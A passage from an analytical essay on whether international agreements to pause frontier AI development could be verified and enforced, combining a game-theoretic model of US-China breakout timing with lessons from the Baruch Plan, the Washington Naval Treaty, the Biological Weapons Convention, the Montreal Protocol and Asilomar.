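Once the value in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs less than 6.89 months to catch up. A fixed inspection standard can fail even before then. A promise to find any violation within a year is good enough at the start, but a follower that breaks out at month 12 would overtake the leader before the inspectors' year is up.

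In the baseline case, the agreement can hold through month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold through month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would resume work on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after an alarm, the agreement can hold only through month 10.9.

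These figures describe what it takes to make cheating unattractive, which is much easier than making it unlikely to succeed. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a breakout would need six times as much monitoring from the start. That would reduce the payoff by about 5.2, while cooperation is only worth 1.5 more than a race. A cautious government may well refuse a treaty that is stable in the model.

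Openness can also shorten the window. Gan's equations imply that if inspections or shared research doubled the rate of diffusion, a follower at the start of a pause would need about nine months instead of 12. The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it leaves out both this effect and the security risks that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Rivals that are more alike

In the model, an agreement is harder to start when the follower depends less on the leader's ideas. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement cannot begin at the original cost of monitoring, though it can at half that cost.

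If the two countries are equal in capability, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats, so how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed, but it never starts if six months' progress is enough.

The United States and China look more like the main example, since China trails by about seven months and has far fewer chips. The leading American companies are more evenly matched, which leaves less time to catch cheating. But evaluators with access similar to an employee's can monitor companies much more cheaply than one state can monitor another, so domestic pacing may still be easier to verify.

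### A five-year pause

Gan tests a proposal, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

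A five-year pause is more than three times the longest that Gan's main example can support. His equations imply that if computing power kept doubling every six months, a follower that broke the pause after four years would catch up in about two months. For monitoring to remain worthwhile at that point, it would have to cost roughly 70% less than in the main example. However, Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, during which both countries could practise inspections and make them cheaper.

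The dates depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, but in one of his simulations the follower overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, and the leader then restarts and still reaches expert-level AI first.

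The assumed level of danger matters even more. The agreement game uses milder risks than Gan's simulations. If the game used the simulations' 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible. An agreement could then hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days.

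Some terms would give the countries more time. If both also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, each would gain more from restraint, and in the main example the agreement could hold until month 25.5. Limiting the growth of computing power would help more, because that growth reduces the time they have. If neither side added chips during the pause, a secret project in its fourth year would be no faster than one in its first, unless its researchers had found better algorithms. But China has reason to refuse such a freeze while it has fewer chips.

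## What made earlier limits between rivals hold or fail?

Even a limit that inspectors can check will fail if countries do better by staying outside it, since no world government can force a state to sign a treaty or keep one. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must therefore attract the countries that matter, give them reason to comply, and get them to behave very differently than they would have otherwise. Many treaties manage only the first two. Nearly every country joined the climate convention of 1992, and all of them complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

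### Why a treaty can stop at three members

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a prisoner's dilemma among many countries to explain why mutual restraint is difficult. Suppose each of ten countries can hold back, which lowers its own payoff by 2.5 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. A country that holds back alone ends up 1.5 worse off, so none does. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

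If the ten countries can sign a treaty whose members choose what is best for the group and keep their word, only three will join. Two members would not cooperate, because each would end up with −0.5. With three, each member gets 0.5, and the seven countries outside get 3 each for doing nothing. No member wants to leave, since the other two would then stop cooperating and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fourth country would not join, because it would get only 1.5 inside the treaty, compared with 3 outside. The ten countries together therefore get 22.5, instead of the 75 they would get if all of them cooperated.

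In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 2.5, all ten countries would join, because a single departure would make the treaty worthless to the rest. But each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that without penalties, treaties can attract everyone only when there is little to gain from them.

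A penalty on outsiders can change this. When nine countries hold back, the tenth gets a payoff of 9 outside the agreement and 7.5 inside, so any penalty above 1.5 makes joining the better choice. But the members must be able to impose it. If the penalty is a trade ban that lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2 for each member, it is large enough only once eight countries have joined.

The members could instead threaten to drop their own restraint if anyone cheats, as in the grim trigger, but this threat is hard to believe when there are many countries. Suppose one of the ten cheats for a year, and its punishment is to restrain itself the next year while the other nine do not. The nine would each get 1 that year from the offender's restraint, but 7.5 if they forgave the offender at once, so they would do better to forgive. With only three countries, the other two would each get 1 from punishing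 and 0.5 from forgiving, so they would punish. Barrett proves that two patient countries can always sustain full restraint this way, but this may not work with as few as three.

That is encouraging for the United States and China, but the theory assumes that all countries are alike and that each can see what the others do.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up to an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible aims. Many American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin wanted to end that monopoly and had sped up his own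 project after Hiroshima.

The United States had spent about $2 billion on its bomb, and neither it nor the Soviet Union stopped work during the postwar talks on controlling atomic weapons. The United States also had no good substitute for the bomb, because its forces were shrinking after the war and defending Europe without atomic weapons would have taken a much larger army.

An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had concluded that inspections would not be enough, so an international authority should own the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium while the United States could still back out. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to reveal their only two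 bargaining chips, their uranium and their scientific progress, before it decided whether to continue.

Baruch also insisted on swift punishment that no country could veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond only by threatening war, which a veto could not prevent. The Soviet counterproposal required the destruction of all bombs within three months but left each country to punish violations under its own laws.

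Ten countries supported the American plan in the final vote in December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had so many problems that better diplomacy probably would not have saved it. They also caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the order of the steps alone would have been enough to make the plan fail, since each side asked the other to give up its main advantage first.

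### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

A quarter of a century earlier, the leading naval powers had agreed to limit their most powerful weapons, largely to save money. The US Navy's planners wanted American and British battle fleets of a million tons each and a Japanese fleet of 600,000 tons, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Politicians in all three countries balked at the cost. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the new head of the navy that spending had to come down, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Japan's chief delegate also saw a military advantage, because in return for limiting its own navy, Japan would face a smaller American fleet in the Pacific.

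The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The United States had already spent more than $300 million on the 15 that were still under construction. The treaty, signed in February 1922, fixed the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), required the three largest navies to dispose of all their capital ships, "built or building", except those on an agreed list.

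Money already spent on ships still influenced the terms. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just finished. To restore the balance, the conference let the United States complete two more ships and Britain build two new ones. The United States and Japan also turned some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers.

The navies could still build other kinds of ships. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the argument became so heated that the conference dropped any limit on the number or total tonnage of smaller warships. It restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the powers soon competed to build cruisers of that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop them. They agreed on overall limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines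 only in 1930, in London, and France and Italy did not join the main ones.

The Washington treaty had no inspectors and no penalties. Each navy could rely largely on its own intelligence to detect cheating, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard and its armour and heavy guns make it hard to mistake for a merchant ship. Any country that cheated on a large scale could expect the others to start building again. Some countries cheated on the weight of individual ships, but the limits on capital ships largely held until December 1934. By then, officers who resented the ratio had become dominant in Japan, and it gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

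### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The United States gave up very little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and the army was already destroying the stocks it had built up since the 1940s. Nuclear weapons were an obvious substitute, and Nixon's advisers considered germs unreliable in battle. They also feared that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help countries without nuclear weapons.

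The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no set penalties. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

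Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and, if he was right about his colleagues, also kept Soviet scientists from learning that the United States had stopped.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would learn about its defences against biological attack and its companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. It is especially likely to arise in biology because research for weapons can look much like research for vaccines.

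According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the convention has 189 parties and none has ever withdrawn. This is weak evidence that members comply, because a state that can cheat in secret has no need to withdraw.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did, because preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the modest cost of replacing them. The harder problem was to bring poorer countries into the treaty and keep production from moving to countries outside it.

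Chemical companies had invested heavily in making CFCs, but they were also best placed to develop replacements. By phasing out CFCs, the Montreal Protocol created a market for those replacements, so the largest producers could stay in business.

Governments report how much of each chemical they produce, import and export, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, emissions fell again.

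Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the chemicals it controls, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They have never had to use this ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the ban, factories could have moved to non-member countries. In 1990 members added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and by July 2007 rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion.

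The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1998 members had amended or adjusted it seven times, and the chemicals were being phased out. Nearly every country is now a member.

### Asilomar, 1975

The rivals at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, were scientists rather than states. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, which combine DNA from different organisms, until they knew more about the risk of creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous.

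The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 wanted to continue with a promising technique, but they feared an accident and the rules that politicians might write after one. They had little invested in the technique, which was about two years old, and nobody was selling anything made with it. They could do other experiments during the pause, and could later use weakened bacteria bred not to survive outside the laboratory.

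In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, and the pause held for about seven months with no known violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, and a biologist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing the result. At first the only penalty was a damaged reputation. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health also required the scientists it funded to follow safety guidelines based on the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The authorities began to relax these guidelines a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

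The restraint did not extend to the Soviet weapons programme, which was setting out to use the same techniques on disease-causing microbes.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the parties wanted | Already invested | Substitutes | Checking | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | US: controls first. Soviet Union: disarmament first, and its own bomb | About $2 billion by the US | None | International ownership and inspections, never set up | Punishment without a veto, never agreed | No treaty, then an arms race |
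| Washington Naval Treaty | Lower spending, no rival far ahead | Hundreds of millions of dollars in unfinished ships | Cruisers, carriers, submarines | Each navy's own intelligence | None, except renewed building | Largely held for capital ships until 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | US: to stop the spread of weapons it had given up. Soviet Union: to keep them secretly | Large weapons programmes | Nuclear weapons | None | None set in advance | The Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
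| Montreal Protocol | To protect the ozone layer at modest cost | CFC factories | New chemicals, often from the same companies | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade ban on outsiders | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Asilomar | To continue research without an accident | Very little | Other experiments, weakened bacteria | Publication in a small field | Reputation, later loss of funding | Held, then gave way to lighter rules |

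The amount of money already spent does not explain why some limits held and others failed. Navies broke up half-built battleships, while the Soviet Union enlarged a weapons programme that it could have closed. It seems to matter more whether the parties had something else to build, sell or study, as they did in Washington, Montreal and Asilomar. But a substitute can also defeat the purpose of a limit, as cruisers partly did when navies built them instead of battleships. Checking compliance mattered most when one party still badly wanted what the limit prohibited.

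### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they have a large stake in common. Frontier AI has few leading developers, nearly all of them in two countries. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Nuclear technology has a similar bottleneck. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that it depends on "specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world".

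The gains expected from AI give rivals a strong reason to reject limits on it. Giving up CFCs cost industrial countries little, but a country that holds back on AI may forgo enormous profits and military power. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less to a country once it can retaliate after any attack. With AI, there is no obvious point at which a larger lead stops being useful.

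AI also changes much faster than battleships did. At the pace METR measured, the length of software task that models can handle would grow about a hundredfold during two years of negotiations, so negotiators could end up limiting something that no longer mattered. They could also limit the wrong thing, as in 1922, when the treaty capped battleships and navies competed by building cruisers instead. Kaplan warns of a similar problem in AI, that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

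Another difference from 1946 is that private companies are developing AI, whereas governments owned the bomb projects. *Silicon Sovereigns* observes that organisations like the UN are often badly suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can still limit private industry, but the largest producers of the chemicals it restricted had a replacement to sell. AI companies under a cap could sell their existing models, but these would only partly replace the models the cap ruled out.

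Progress inside an AI company is about as hard to see as work in a Soviet germ laboratory. But distinguishing military from civilian work, which made biological inspections difficult, might be less of a problem for AI. If a cap covered all large training runs, inspectors would not have to make that distinction, though they would still have to tell training apart from running models for customers.

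Visible harm could also change what governments will accept. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the 1946 plans got a serious hearing because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and a terrible war had made ordinary politics look inadequate. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened people in the industry, but it did not make ordinary politics look inadequate.

### Are old treaties a fair guide?

Governments mostly sign treaties they expect to be able to keep. If they considered a hundred possible limits, signed the twenty easiest and kept eighteen of those, their compliance rate would be 90%, but it would be almost no guide to whether they would keep the other eighty. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996. They thought states comply with most treaties without much enforcement because they avoid signing demanding ones.

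Known cases are a biased sample, because nobody keeps a full list of limits that governments never seriously discussed. Including hard cases that failed, such as the Baruch Plan, corrects for this a little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sensibly cites its precedents as evidence that such terms are feasible, not that they would work for AI. Hindsight creates a bias in the other direction, because a problem that a treaty has solved tends to look easy afterwards. Barrett makes this point about the ozone layer, where the treaty's design made a huge difference.

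A more basic objection is that AI is too unlike weapons or chemicals for the comparison to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found many differences that critics can cite: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, because they can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

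Past arms control seems to offer lessons for AI, as long as nobody treats an old treaty as a template. One author in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That objection doesn't depend on how bombs work, so it is one more reason to expect Beijing to refuse a freeze on chips.

Some of the differences between AI and nuclear technology are also smaller than they look. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Critics of an AI version object that software is intangible and that states don't agree on the risk, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But training a frontier model takes many physical chips, and independent tests of models could narrow the disagreement about risk, though they would help less with disputes about models that nobody has built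 yet.

### Minimum participation

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* why even countries that would rather let others bear the cost may accept such a rule.

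In the ten-country example, a rule that all ten must join works much better when the other nine would really abandon the agreement if one refused. The country that refused would then get 0 instead of 7.5. But the other nine can still get 6.5 each by changing the rule and going ahead without it, in which case the country that refused gets 9. A country that expects them to do this has a reason to refuse. The United States and China probably would abandon an agreement if the other refused, as neither is likely to accept a long pause while the other continues.

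An AI agreement would need a carefully chosen threshold for taking effect. By Pilz and colleagues' count, the United States could by itself meet a rule requiring two-thirds of computing power, and with every other country except China it could reach 85%. Naming the countries that must join would be simpler. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did this with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. But a long list is risky. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests named 44 countries and has still not come into force.

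### Penalties on outsiders

The closest AI equivalent of Montreal's trade ban would be reserving advanced chips, the machines that make them and rented computing power for members. The threat would be believable because, as with Montreal, members would have a reason to carry it out. An outsider with plenty of chips could overtake them. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer to relax its export controls if China joined, though the extra chips would let China advance faster if it later abandoned the limits.

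Members would need some other way to put pressure on the United States. Trade pressure can work on a small scale. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. A president would be much less likely to give way over a technology he considered vital to national security.

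Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. They also fail when the offender has to punish itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could hold out for a higher one. An AI agreement that made a cheat pause longer the next time would have the same flaw.

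### Shared benefits

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, and they might agree not to host one in return for money or cheap access to AI, much as poorer countries accepted payments from the Montreal Protocol's fund. A country close to the frontier would want more. Sharing a leading model's weights or training methods with it would be generous but would shorten the response window. The leader could more safely share medicines developed with AI, or let the country use a model that runs in the leader's data centres. The country might not trust an offer of access, though, since the leader could cut it off in any dispute.

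### Review dates

Finke surveyed nuclear, naval and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which its purpose has been achieved and it can end. He proposes a five-year cap on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes control. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

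Five years is a long time to leave such a cap unchanged, because better algorithms loosen it every year. The Montreal Protocol's members revised their treaty far more often, even though the chemicals themselves hardly changed. Finke also points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can prepare to speed up once it does, and that a fixed date lets lobbyists plan their campaigns around it. Frequent reviews that can tighten the limit as well as relax it would reduce both problems, but they would give each government more chances to reopen negotiations.

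Finke's proposal would let a member leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members might have to respond to an outsider that had started to build one. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which suited ships that took years to build. In Gan's main example, a follower that breaks out two years into a pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up. Four months' warning would therefore be very valuable to the leader, but a government planning a breakout would have little reason to give it.
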